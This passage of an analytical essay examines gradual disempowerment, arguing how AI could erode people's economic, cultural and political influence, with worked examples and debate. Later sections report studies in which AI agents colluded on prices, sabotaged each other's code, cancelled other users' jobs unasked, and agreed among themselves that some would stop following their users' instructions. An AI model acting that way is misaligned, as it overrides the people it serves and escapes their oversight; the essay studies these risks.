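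Their best argument is that some failures show up only when the human and the AI work together. Suppose a doctor and her program read 100 scans. The program is better at 50 of them and the doctor at the other 50. On each set, the better reader gets 95 per cent right and the other gets 75 per cent. Together they get 95 scans right if she relies on the program for the 50 it is better at, but only 75 if she relies on it for the other 50. She relies on it equally often in both cases, and testing the doctor or the program alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

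They also consider the objection that better-designed supervision would be enough, and reply that AI changes the habits of thought people use to supervise it. The evidence on lost skills makes this plausible, but it is a reason to protect those habits and doesn't show that the supervisor and the AI are one thing.

Treating a person and an AI as one system can hide which of them is in charge. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the two are coupled by their mutual information, meaning how much the decisions of one reveal about the decisions of the other. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it would be equally high whether the AI faithfully followed the person or the person did whatever the AI suggested. To know whether the pair is aligned, a developer still has to distinguish the person from the AI and ask whose aims the pair is following.

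Every version of the merger argument has the same weakness, whether or not it involves electrodes in the brain. It counts the AI as part of the person, which turns a conflict between two agents into a conflict within one without resolving it. Similarly, if an insurer and its policyholders signed a paper declaring themselves a single organisation, the insurer could still refuse claims, and the policyholders could no longer take their business elsewhere.

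## How institutions could stop depending on people

Policyholders who can take their business elsewhere have some power over an insurer, even if nobody who works there cares about them. The insurer's clerks also have some power, because it can't settle claims without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep whole economies, cultures and states working in their favour in much the same way. If AI does the clerks' work, the clerks lose their power, even if the AI does exactly what the insurer wants. This process is called gradual disempowerment.

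### The argument in six claims

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
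4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If many of them drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Explicit control is the influence people exercise on purpose, for example by voting a minister out. Implicit alignment comes from an institution's own needs. A government that wants tax revenue in twenty years has a reason to keep children healthy and teach them to read, whether or not any parent votes for it. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

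Suppose a manager at the insurer wants to refuse valid claims and pay only the customers who appeal. If 10,000 customers have valid claims of £200 each and 30 per cent of them would never appeal, this saves £600,000. If clerks had to write the refusal letters, some of them would object, pay anyway or ring a newspaper. Software would send the letters without objecting. The clerks' power to resist was never written into a rule, so the insurer can remove it by replacing them with software, without repealing anything.

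One forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the argument's assumption that today's institutions are aligned well enough for people to notice and correct problems. If that assumption is wrong, everything that depends on it needs another look. This seems a reasonable criticism of the word "fairly" in the paper's claim that societal systems are "fairly aligned", but it doesn't make the future look any safer. If institutions serve people badly now, people have less to lose from AI, but they are also less able to stop things getting worse.

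The argument depends mostly on the third claim, which history supports only loosely. Entire economies depended on the work of enslaved people, who had almost no say in how those economies ran because their owners could force them to work. Pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them. So an institution's need for people gives them influence only if they can withhold what it needs, and laws and votes can protect people nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has tested whether votes would protect a whole population that nobody needed.

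### The economy

Workers receive about 60 per cent of US GDP as pay, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies therefore have to offer jobs that people will take and products that people will buy. AI could replace people as workers and later as decision-makers, when software chooses a company's suppliers, sets its prices and decides where it invests.

Competition drives institutions to replace people with AI. An insurer that keeps its clerks while its rivals use cheaper software has to charge more and loses customers, whatever its managers prefer. People may also react before AI can replace them. A student who expects AI to do accountancy before she qualifies has less reason to train, and employers have less reason to pay for her training. AI then faces weaker human competition.

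Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic power shrinks, although they may be richer than before. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the ability to get what they need.

Consumers can buy far more than before while their purchases direct a smaller share of the economy. Suppose output is 100, of which workers get 60 and the owners of capital get 40. Workers spend everything they earn and owners spend a quarter, so consumers spend 70 and the other 30 is invested. AI then triples output to 300, but workers' share falls to a fifth. Workers still earn 60, while owners get 240 and still spend a quarter of it, so consumer spending rises to 120. That is 40 per cent of output, down from 70 per cent. The remaining 180 is invested, which might mean data centres that make components for other data centres.

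If pay fell to 2 per cent of output instead, workers would earn 6, a tenth of their old income. Those without savings or state support would have to bid for land and electricity against companies that wanted both for computing.

The owners in this example are people too, so a shift from wages to profits makes some people poorer without in itself reducing human control. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, the owners would also have to stop deciding what their capital does. Competition could push them to do this, because capital grows more slowly when its owner spends the profits or insists on approving every investment than when she reinvests everything and leaves the decisions to software. But a rich owner who doesn't mind falling behind can ignore that pressure for a long time, so the argument is less convincing here than for wages.

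### Culture

Culture has depended on people because, until recently, only people could create ideas, pass them on and live by them. This limited how harmful a successful idea could be. For example, an idea that stops its followers from having children has to keep finding converts to survive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

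AI can now write songs and articles, choose their audience and discuss them afterwards. It can also take the place of a friend. The incentive is partly cost, since a company can produce a thousand versions of a story for less than it would pay a writer for one. Many users also prefer the result because a program is always available and adapts to them, so this change can happen without anyone being forced to accept it.

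In the end state, ideas would spread because they suit AI systems or the companies that run them, and they might change too fast for people to find out which ones are harmful to them. AI systems might also be part of the audience. If travellers use AI agents to choose hotels, hotels have a reason to write descriptions that persuade the agents, and those descriptions will be the ones that survive.

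Culture seems likely to depend on people for longer than the economy does. A company can replace its workforce and still need human customers, and it has to hold their attention to sell them anything. This need for attention aligns culture with people only weakly, because people often give their attention to things they later regret. The alignment would be weaker still if most people had little money to spend, since advertisers would have less reason to care what they watched.

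### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator depends on all three. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit was unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Democracies also give people explicit control through elections and courts, but those too rely on officials who will carry out a result or ruling that goes against the government.

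AI could assess taxes, decide benefit claims, watch for crime and operate weapons. Governments have good reasons to let it, since citizens want quicker decisions at lower cost, and a country that doesn't automate its army may fall behind a rival that does. Leaders who fear their own people have a further reason to replace police and soldiers with software, because people in those jobs may desert when protests grow large.

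The end state could still look democratic, with elections continuing while AI systems draft, interpret and enforce the laws in such detail that neither voters nor legislators can follow what the state is doing. The health ministry in the opening example has already moved a little in this direction. Its minister can still reject a budget but has nobody left who could prepare a different one. In a harsher version, a government that no longer needed people for tax revenue or policing could treat its citizens as a cost.

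### A treasury that no longer lives on wages

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. They also argue that pressure on any one of the economy, culture and the state spreads to the other two. An invented country with ten million adults can show both effects. All amounts of money are in billions of pounds a year.

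| | At the start | Fifteen years later |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 200 | 80 |
| Tax on wages, at 30 per cent | 60 | 24 |
| AI companies' profits | 20 | 200 |
| Tax on those profits, at 25 per cent | 5 | 50 |
| Other taxes | 35 | 30 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 104 |

The treasury is slightly better off, so nothing in its accounts looks alarming, but its incentives have changed. Suppose a training scheme costs £2 billion a year and raises wages by 5 per cent. At first it brings in £3 billion of extra tax and pays for itself. Fifteen years later it brings in only £1.2 billion, and a careful, well-meaning official recommends closing it.

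Now one AI company, which pays £20 billion of the £50 billion, threatens to move abroad unless the government drops a rule requiring a person to approve every refusal of credit or insurance. The government would lose 19 per cent of its revenue if the company left, so it agrees. At the start, it would have lost at most 5 per cent even if every AI company had left. Banks and insurers then dismiss the staff who approved refusals. Wages fall by another £4 billion and AI profits rise by £6 billion, so the treasury gains £0.3 billion and depends a little more on the companies.

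The same money affects culture. If workers and AI companies each spend 1 per cent of their income on shaping public opinion, workers spend £2 billion at the start and the companies spend £0.2 billion. Fifteen years later, workers spend £0.8 billion and the companies spend £2 billion and also run the assistants that many voters ask about politics. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare this kind of influence to the tobacco industry's influence on politics and culture. If public opinion becomes friendlier to the companies, the government can more easily accept their next demand.

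But voters in this country could still elect a party that doubled the tax on AI profits to 50 per cent and shared out the extra £50 billion, or £5,000 for each adult. Whether they would succeed depends on how credible the companies' threat to leave is and on what voters have come to believe. The loop puts pressure on democratic control but would not necessarily overcome it, and people who see their position worsening may organise against it.

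### What oil states suggest

Some governments already live on money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. The usual theory is that a government with oil revenue can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a strong police force, so it has less need to bargain with its people. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

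Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons mix up the effect of oil with other differences between countries. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals generally didn't make a country less democratic. Researchers still disagree about this, but oil revenue clearly doesn't have the same effect everywhere.

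Norway is the best-known exception. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it later put most of the revenue into a public fund that invests abroad. Botswana discovered large diamond deposits soon after independence in 1966 and has held regular multi-party elections since. These cases suggest that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, which is encouraging for established democracies that come to depend on taxing AI companies.

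Oil states are a less encouraging precedent for AI, because oil replaces only one of the things a state needs from people. Norway still needs teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors, and most Norwegian adults work and pay tax on their wages. No oil state has been able to do without a human army. AI could in principle replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers within the same few decades, and no country has yet shown that this can go well.

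Qatar and the United Arab Emirates resemble relative disempowerment more closely. Their citizens have high incomes and generous public services but little say in government. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the residents and do most of the work. They have even less say, because an employer can replace them and the state can send them home. Citizens live much better than these migrants, even though the economy hardly needs citizens as workers and couldn't do without the migrants. The rulers chose to share the wealth with citizens, partly because of family ties, custom and fear of unrest. A state funded by AI might make the same choice, but its citizens would depend on it continuing to do so.

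### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), researchers said that the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment is now, and one called it "a civilization-scale problem". In an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He also argued that people could lose control even if AI systems faithfully followed the people operating them. The paper gives no probability or timetable, as EconoTimes points out, and Duvenaud's figure is a personal judgment about a process that nobody has yet observed in full.

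Researchers can observe whether employers need people less by comparing current white-collar employment with its earlier trend. The gap is a better measure than layoffs because it includes jobs that companies never created. A company that replaces people gradually can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

AI is only one possible cause of such a gap. Higher interest rates also discourage hiring, and many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on the trend chosen for comparison. If white-collar employment was growing unusually fast before 2020, a trend based on those years would overstate the number of missing jobs.

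Call centres are a better test, because chatbots do much of the same work. But companies can also move this work between countries, so a fall in one country's call-centre employment wouldn't show that AI had replaced anyone.

Labour's share of income has fallen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. This figure covers businesses outside farming, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy. Much of the decline happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before chatbots could replace office workers. Economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. AI may be adding to the fall, but its contribution can't be measured from the labour share alone.

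Inside companies, the change looks modest so far. EconoTimes describes an April 2026 report by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. In the applications it examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, with no consistent effect on the skills they needed. A supervisor can still object to what the system does, so the company keeps the kind of check that the insurer's clerks provided, though it may have far fewer people in a position to object.

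Governments are using more AI as well. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that eleven federal agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before, with uses of generative AI rising from 32 to 282. In such a count, a program that summarises meetings and one that decides who gets a visa are each a single use. The count also wouldn't change if an office kept the same program but stopped checking its decisions.

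These figures don't measure political influence, which doesn't necessarily fall with employment. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, but farmers have kept their subsidies and much of their influence in Congress. To support the full argument, researchers would have to show that institutions which need people less also respond to them less, and that the first change caused the second. They might compare regions where governments have come to rely less on taxing wages with similar regions where they haven't, and see whether the former became slower to act on what residents wanted. The data available in late 2026 don't establish that this is happening, but they don't rule it out, because the effect might not become visible until AI has replaced much more human work.

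In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) suggest looking at decisions directly by tracking how many members of "decisive coalitions" are human. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. Suppose the insurer's appeals panel has three people and two AI systems and decides by majority. The three people can settle any appeal if they agree. If the insurer replaces one of them with a third AI system, the three AI systems can settle any appeal if they agree, and the two remaining people can't win one without an AI's vote. Employment statistics would record this change only as the loss of one job.

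## Whether a loyal AI for every person would be enough

The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people could keep their influence if each had a loyal AI. On the insurer's appeals panel, for example, the number of human members would matter much less if each AI member voted exactly as some particular person wished. Suppose researchers solve single-user alignment (also called single-single alignment), so that an AI reliably serves the one person or organisation it works for. A clerk could ask her AI whether automation is reducing the influence of people like her, and a shareholder could ask whether the insurer will still answer to him in ten years. If the answers were alarming, they could tell their AIs to do something about it. In the online debate that followed the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, some alignment researchers argued that people with such advisers wouldn't drift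 into disaster, because somebody would ask, hear the truth and act on it.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz says he thinks people would voluntarily hand over more and more power even to AI that was aligned with its user and developer. He doubts that humanity would survive this for long.

### Income without work

Tom Davidson gives a detailed version of the objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own capital, and that a loyal AI could invest it for them as well as any rival could. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on. Governments could also tax that pay at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

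Few people own much capital, so Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money from taxes on AI, make them invest it, and let them spend only the returns. In the invented country that doubled its tax on AI profits, each adult would get £5,000 a year. If they invested it all at 5 per cent and reinvested the returns for 20 years, each would have about £165,000, which would then earn about £8,300 a year. The scheme could work, but it would have to start long before people needed the income.

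In a reply to the post, Kulveit objected that property rights and taxes depend on the state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state more than they do now. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. But a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas someone who lives on investment returns loses her only income if the state stops protecting her investments, and she has no work to withhold in protest.

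Ownership doesn't guarantee control either. Kulveit's example is the British tax office, which still collects revenue in the king's name although the king has almost no say in how the government raises or spends it. Another participant pointed out that English kings lost their power in open conflict, since Parliament fought and beheaded one and later overthrew another. The example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it's a poor example of someone losing power without noticing.

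### A few powerful people instead of none

Davidson thinks power is much more likely to end up with a few people than with nobody. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful advisers and strong selfish reasons to stay in charge, and they are few enough to reach a deal.

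The clerk loses her influence either way, but the remedies differ. If the danger is that a small elite holds control, it matters most who owns AI companies, who commands automated police forces and whether elections can still remove a government. Spreading ownership more widely wouldn't be enough if even the elite loses control.

Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people would be in control. In his view, a president or chief executive often serves the institution more than it serves them, and AI working for an institution would follow the institution's interests. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the state as a whole, its human leaders might just approve whatever the systems proposed. If the systems were loyal to the president, a republic would become a personal dictatorship, which the state and its citizens would resist.

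Institutions constrain their leaders, and a chief executive who refuses to automate may lose her job. But so far boards have always replaced chief executives with other humans, so the constraint hasn't moved power away from people as a group. The critics also doubt that shareholders or ministers would knowingly approve a structure that left them with no power.

Davidson then tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling truthful advisers because the advisers' warnings make the companies look bad. Hundreds of people would have to agree to change course, but they distrust one another and have no urgent selfish reason to agree, because they expect to stay alive and comfortable. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely.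 The scenario is a serious problem for the objection, because loyal AI protects people only if companies offer it and people choose it.

### Safeguards that rely on one another

Kulveit has compared the debate to a shell game. Someone who hears that people may lose their economic power replies that the state will redistribute wealth. If told that the state may stop depending on its citizens, they reply that democratic values will protect people. If told that AI may reshape those values, they return to an economic or political remedy. Kulveit has noticed this particularly among specialists, who know one system well and assume the others will keep working.

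Safeguards that share a weakness protect people much less than they appear to. Suppose property rights, elections and public opinion each have an 80 per cent chance of protecting people. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent (0.2³). If they all fail for the same reason, such as institutions no longer needing people, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent.

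This is a good argument for examining the safeguards together, but it doesn't show that they will fail together. They can also support each other. For example, people who have money and votes can defend a free press, which in turn helps them keep both.

Kulveit also questions where the loyal adviser would come from. Large companies and governments produce the most capable AI systems, and weaker AI will already have changed those institutions by the time better systems arrive. A person whose adviser comes from such an institution might learn that her government no longer needs her, and find that the adviser won't help her do anything disruptive about it.

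### Good advice with a bad result

Even if every person had a perfectly loyal AI, everyone could end up worse off. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish problems of control, in which an AI fails to follow the wishes of its principal (the person it acts for), from problems of cooperation, in which AIs that do follow those wishes work badly together. They prove that solving control problems doesn't solve cooperation problems. In some games, every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and always chooses its best response, yet the only stable outcome is almost as bad for the group as the game allows.

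An invented game shows how this could happen with delegation. Two insurers each make £10 million a year in profit, and each insurer's owners have a perfectly loyal AI adviser. An insurer can leave its decisions to people or delegate them to AI. If only one delegates, it becomes faster and cheaper and takes £6 million of the other's profit. If both do, neither gains an advantage. Owners who delegate also lose some of their ability to understand and steer the company, and they consider this as bad as losing £4 million a year. The table shows the result for one insurer's owners, in millions of pounds.

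| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Delegate | 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

Delegating leaves the owners £2 million better off whatever the rival does, so both advisers correctly recommend it. But the owners then end up with £6 million each instead of £10 million. If they ask whether they are losing control, the advisers truthfully say yes and still recommend delegating. The same choice can come up with every new kind of decision.

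Critics of the paper would dispute the £4 million. They argue that a fully aligned AI could compete as hard as any other and still let its owners decide what to do with the proceeds. Delegating would then cost the owners nothing, and both insurers would stay at £10 million. Making an AI trustworthy might also be expensive at first but cheap afterwards. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects the cost to persist, because companies will keep finding ways to gain performance by giving up some safety. The conclusion depends heavily on this cost, which nobody has measured for AI that can run a company.

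Advisers built on the same model can also fail together by giving everyone the same advice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and AI agents chose between roads after a shared warning about what other drivers would do. The agents kept avoiding the less crowded road. Of 240 human participants, 129 had an average journey of under an hour, but none of the agents did. People varied more in how they responded, which may have spread them more evenly between the roads.

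### Advisers that can make binding agreements

Now suppose the insurers' advisers can sign a contract requiring any insurer that delegates to pay the other £3 million. An insurer that delegates alone then makes £9 million instead of £12 million, less than the £10 million it would make by keeping people in charge. If its rival delegates, it makes £7 million by keeping people in charge and £6 million by delegating too, since the payments cancel out. Both advisers now recommend keeping people in charge, and each insurer makes £10 million.

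In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agreements of this kind with six language models in four games, one with the same structure as the insurers' choice. They told each model to maximise its own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7 without any help. When they could propose and vote on contracts that moved points between players, they averaged 80. Letting them hand their choice to a mediator with published rules raised the average to about 70, and playing repeatedly against the same opponent raised it to 59. Information about a new opponent's past behaviour helped less, with averages of 23 to 32.

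So self-interested AI can cooperate well when it has the right tools, which supports the optimists. But the experiment enforced every contract the players accepted. If the insurers could hide half of their breaches, the £3 million penalty would cost an average of £1.5 million, and delegating would be profitable again. A higher penalty could fix that if a court could collect it, but countries have no such court. Davidson points out that one country's AI might have to inspect another's training data and code before trusting its promises, and that the other country might refuse for fear of spying. A third insurer that hadn't signed could also take business from the two that had.

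Agreements between loyal agents can also harm everyone else. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight competing agents sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices without one by watching a public list. The insurers' contract could similarly benefit the insurers' owners while policyholders paid more, so the policyholders' advisers would need a say in it too.

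An agreement between agents may require one of them to stop doing what its own user asked. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They began to sabotage each other's work. In 98 per cent of runs with a recent model, Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version ran best, and the losers stopped following their users' instructions. That may have been the most sensible outcome, but the agents agreed to it among themselves.

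### One agent each or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user their own agent with giving all users one shared agent. It tested 77 scenarios across four settings, with up to five models in each. In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their shared computing budget could cover. In the second, programmers competed to get their changes into a piece of software before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic had to move someone's appointment to fit in an urgent patient. In the fourth, groups placed a shared food order or made a joint booking.

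The table gives the results for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when the separate agents could send one another messages.

| Setting and measure | One agent per user (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | One shared agent (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Software deadline: value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
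| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes varied. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents from some other companies often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it committed before seeing the message.

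These failures look more like poor teamwork than like the insurers' dilemma, in which both advisers reason correctly. Some agents also failed their own users. At the clinic, Sonnet 5 often offered urgent patients a waiting list or self-care advice instead of an appointment. Better instructions raised the clinic teams to 95 and 92 per cent, above the shared agent. In the group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62 per cent of the failed Sonnet 5 runs. Retrying without the block fixed 46 and 30 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to impose such rules when agents meet outside a laboratory.

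The study measured how well groups shared a resource over a short task, not whether people kept their influence over an institution. Its comparison also favors the shared agent, because that agent had no owner with separate interests. If one AI allocated a country's money or hospital beds, whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Replacing everyone's separate advisers with one coordinator could therefore solve the cooperation problem by concentrating power as Davidson expects.

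### Disagreements about facts and about "aligned"

Future evidence could settle much of this dispute. People disagree about whether handing decisions to a trustworthy AI does lasting harm, whether companies will sell advisers that tell unwelcome truths, and whether rivals can verify each other's promises. They also disagree about whether the law would keep protecting people whose work nobody needs.

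Other disagreements come from different meanings of "aligned". Kulveit says gradual disempowerment doesn't require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it does require misalignment if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after full reflection. Davidson replied that if AI were aligned even in the first, weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so a better definition wouldn't end their disagreement.

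The definition of "aligned" matters most when a person's own wishes conflict. Suppose a man tells his AI adviser never to bother him with politics. It obeys, and over twenty years he loses any say in how his country is run. The adviser was aligned in the sense that it followed his instructions, but it failed to protect something he would have cared about. If we count an AI as misaligned whenever it lets its user come to ruin, then aligned AI prevents ruin by definition. But we still wouldn't know whether anyone can build such an AI, or whether the man would choose one that ignored his request.

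## Why there may be no clear moment to intervene

Over twenty years, the man who told his adviser never to bother him with politics lost his say in how his country is run, and he couldn't have named the day it happened. Four problems can leave people with no clear moment to intervene. Each step may do too little harm to be worth refusing. The harm may show up only years later. Stopping may get harder in the meantime. And the people who must judge the harm may have changed so much that they no longer see anything wrong. These problems often occur together, but a remedy for one can do nothing for another.

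### Steps too small to refuse

Warren Quinn's philosophy paper *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) imagines an extreme case, in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the case, the device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and the man can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he can try them all before returning to the setting he was on. He may then move up by one, which earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently move back down. Every move seems worth making, since he gets the money and feels no worse. If he makes all of them, he ends up with $10 million and in such pain that he would rather have stayed at 0.

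He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000, so he can't work out where to stop by comparing each setting with the next. The insurer that raises its limit for small claims every year is in much the same position if no single rise noticeably changes how it treats its customers.

Most philosophers agree that the man should stop somewhere, but they disagree about why. Quinn thought he should choose a sensible setting at the start and stick to it, because if he correctly foresaw his later temptation when he made the plan, the plan still binds him. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) discusses a related approach, which asks when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The same question applies to the insurer. If it set its limit at £1,000 knowing that a higher one would save money, it can't later give those savings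 as its reason for raising the limit. It would need to have learned something it didn't expect.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the man can do without a plan. They compare him to someone who browses the web before writing an important memo. One more second of browsing never makes the difference, but enough seconds will, so the person just has to stop at some point while there is still time. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that even if each move up would better satisfy the man's preferences, moving up is sometimes not what he ought to do. These answers seem right for one person. In an office, though, a manager who stops at an arbitrary point has to answer colleagues who ask what is wrong with one more rise, and a written limit helps her do that.

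Unlike the insurer, the man knows exactly what he is trying to avoid, because he can try out setting 1,000 every week. Nobody can try out the thirtieth year of delegation before agreeing to the second.

### Harm that shows up late

Suppose the insurer raises its limit once a year, and each rise saves £2 million. The nth rise eventually costs (2n − 1)/5 million pounds, because customers leave or sue over refusals that nobody checked. The first rise costs £0.2 million, the second £0.6 million, and so on. Each cost appears five years after the rise that caused it. After N rises, the final result in millions of pounds is:

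net gain = 2N − N²/5

| Rises made | Total saved | Total cost in the end | Net gain | Latest cost visible when deciding on the last rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 | None |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 8 | 16 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 24 | 28.8 | −4.8 | 2.6 |

The insurer does best to stop after the fifth rise, which costs £1.8 million, because the sixth costs £2.2 million, more than it saves. But a board that stops as soon as it sees a rise costing more than it saved won't see the cost of the sixth until year 11, when it has already made ten. Even then the accounts show a net gain, with £20 million saved and £7.2 million lost. The other £12.8 million of costs arrive over the next four years and wipe out that gain.

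If the harm takes d rises to appear, a board following this rule stops after 5 + d rises and ends up with £(5 − d²/5) million. The damage grows with the square of the number of rises made before people see the harm. If the harm took five years to appear and the insurer raised its limit twice a year, it would make ten rises in that time and end up £15 million worse off than if it had never started. If it raised the limit only once every five years, it would finish with £4.8 million of the possible £5 million. This is a good argument for going slowly, even if nobody can predict what the harm will be.

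A board that knew how long the delay was could allow for it, but it would need evidence that went back far enough. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for example, was too short to reveal a loss of skill that took five years to appear.

### Control that gets harder with time

In this example, stopping is as easy in year 11 as in year 5, but David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that it usually gets harder. In what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the first year, the health ministry could have kept its forecasters by paying their salaries, but it had no evidence that it would need them. Fifteen years later it may have the evidence, but it would have to train a new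 team with nobody left to teach it.

Jedlička cites fossil fuels as a case where people recognised the harm only after the technology was deeply entrenched. He points out that people often get locked into a technology for reasons that have little to do with its quality, such as money already spent, office routines and the need to do what others do. For example, American railways had more than twenty track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to decide which one became standard.

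The dilemma describes a tendency with exceptions. In 1987 governments agreed to cut back CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, although industry had relied on them for about half a century. But chemical companies could make substitutes, and people had not lost the ability to do without CFCs. The ministry, however, would have to replace its model with people who can forecast, and it no longer has them.

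Reversing the integration may also fail to restore what was there before. A system shows hysteresis when removing a cause doesn't undo its effect, as when a steel needle stays magnetic after the magnet is gone. Jolakoski and colleagues' model of cognitive decline has this property.

Hysteresis changes what the insurer should do in year 11. Reversing the last five rises would mean giving up the £10 million they save. If that also undid the £15 million of harm they cause, the insurer would be back at its best result. But if it undid only half of the harm, because some customers have left for good and the clerks who knew the work have found other jobs, the insurer would give up £10 million to avoid £7.5 million of harm. Even the tenth rise, the most harmful, wouldn't be worth reversing, since the insurer would give up £2 million to avoid £1.9 million of harm. The board would therefore be right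 to leave all five rises in place, even though they were all mistakes.

### Judges who have changed

The insurer's board judges every rise by the same standard. Puzzles like Quinn's rest on a similar assumption, since the self-torturer still hates pain at setting 900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mainly limits its discussion to people who keep the same broad concerns throughout, and it accepts that someone who changes enough may have no lasting concerns by which to judge the result. The doctor may be such a person. If ten years with her program have led her to believe that a good consultation is a quick one, she would have no complaint about the change.

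An organisation's standards can also shift without anyone changing their mind, as new people replace those who leave. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly wrote in 1995 that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody noticed the full decline. Suppose the share of decisions that an insurer's staff could explain to a customer falls by 3 per cent a year, and each employee stays for ten years. Over 30 years the share falls by 60 per cent, but each employee sees it fall by only about 26 per cent.

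Old records would show the whole decline, but they wouldn't make anyone mind it. Staff might read them and feel relieved that they no longer have to explain so much. Setting a limit in advance doesn't solve this problem either, because the people who inherit it can repeal it in the sincere and sometimes correct belief that it is out of date.

### What an off switch can stop

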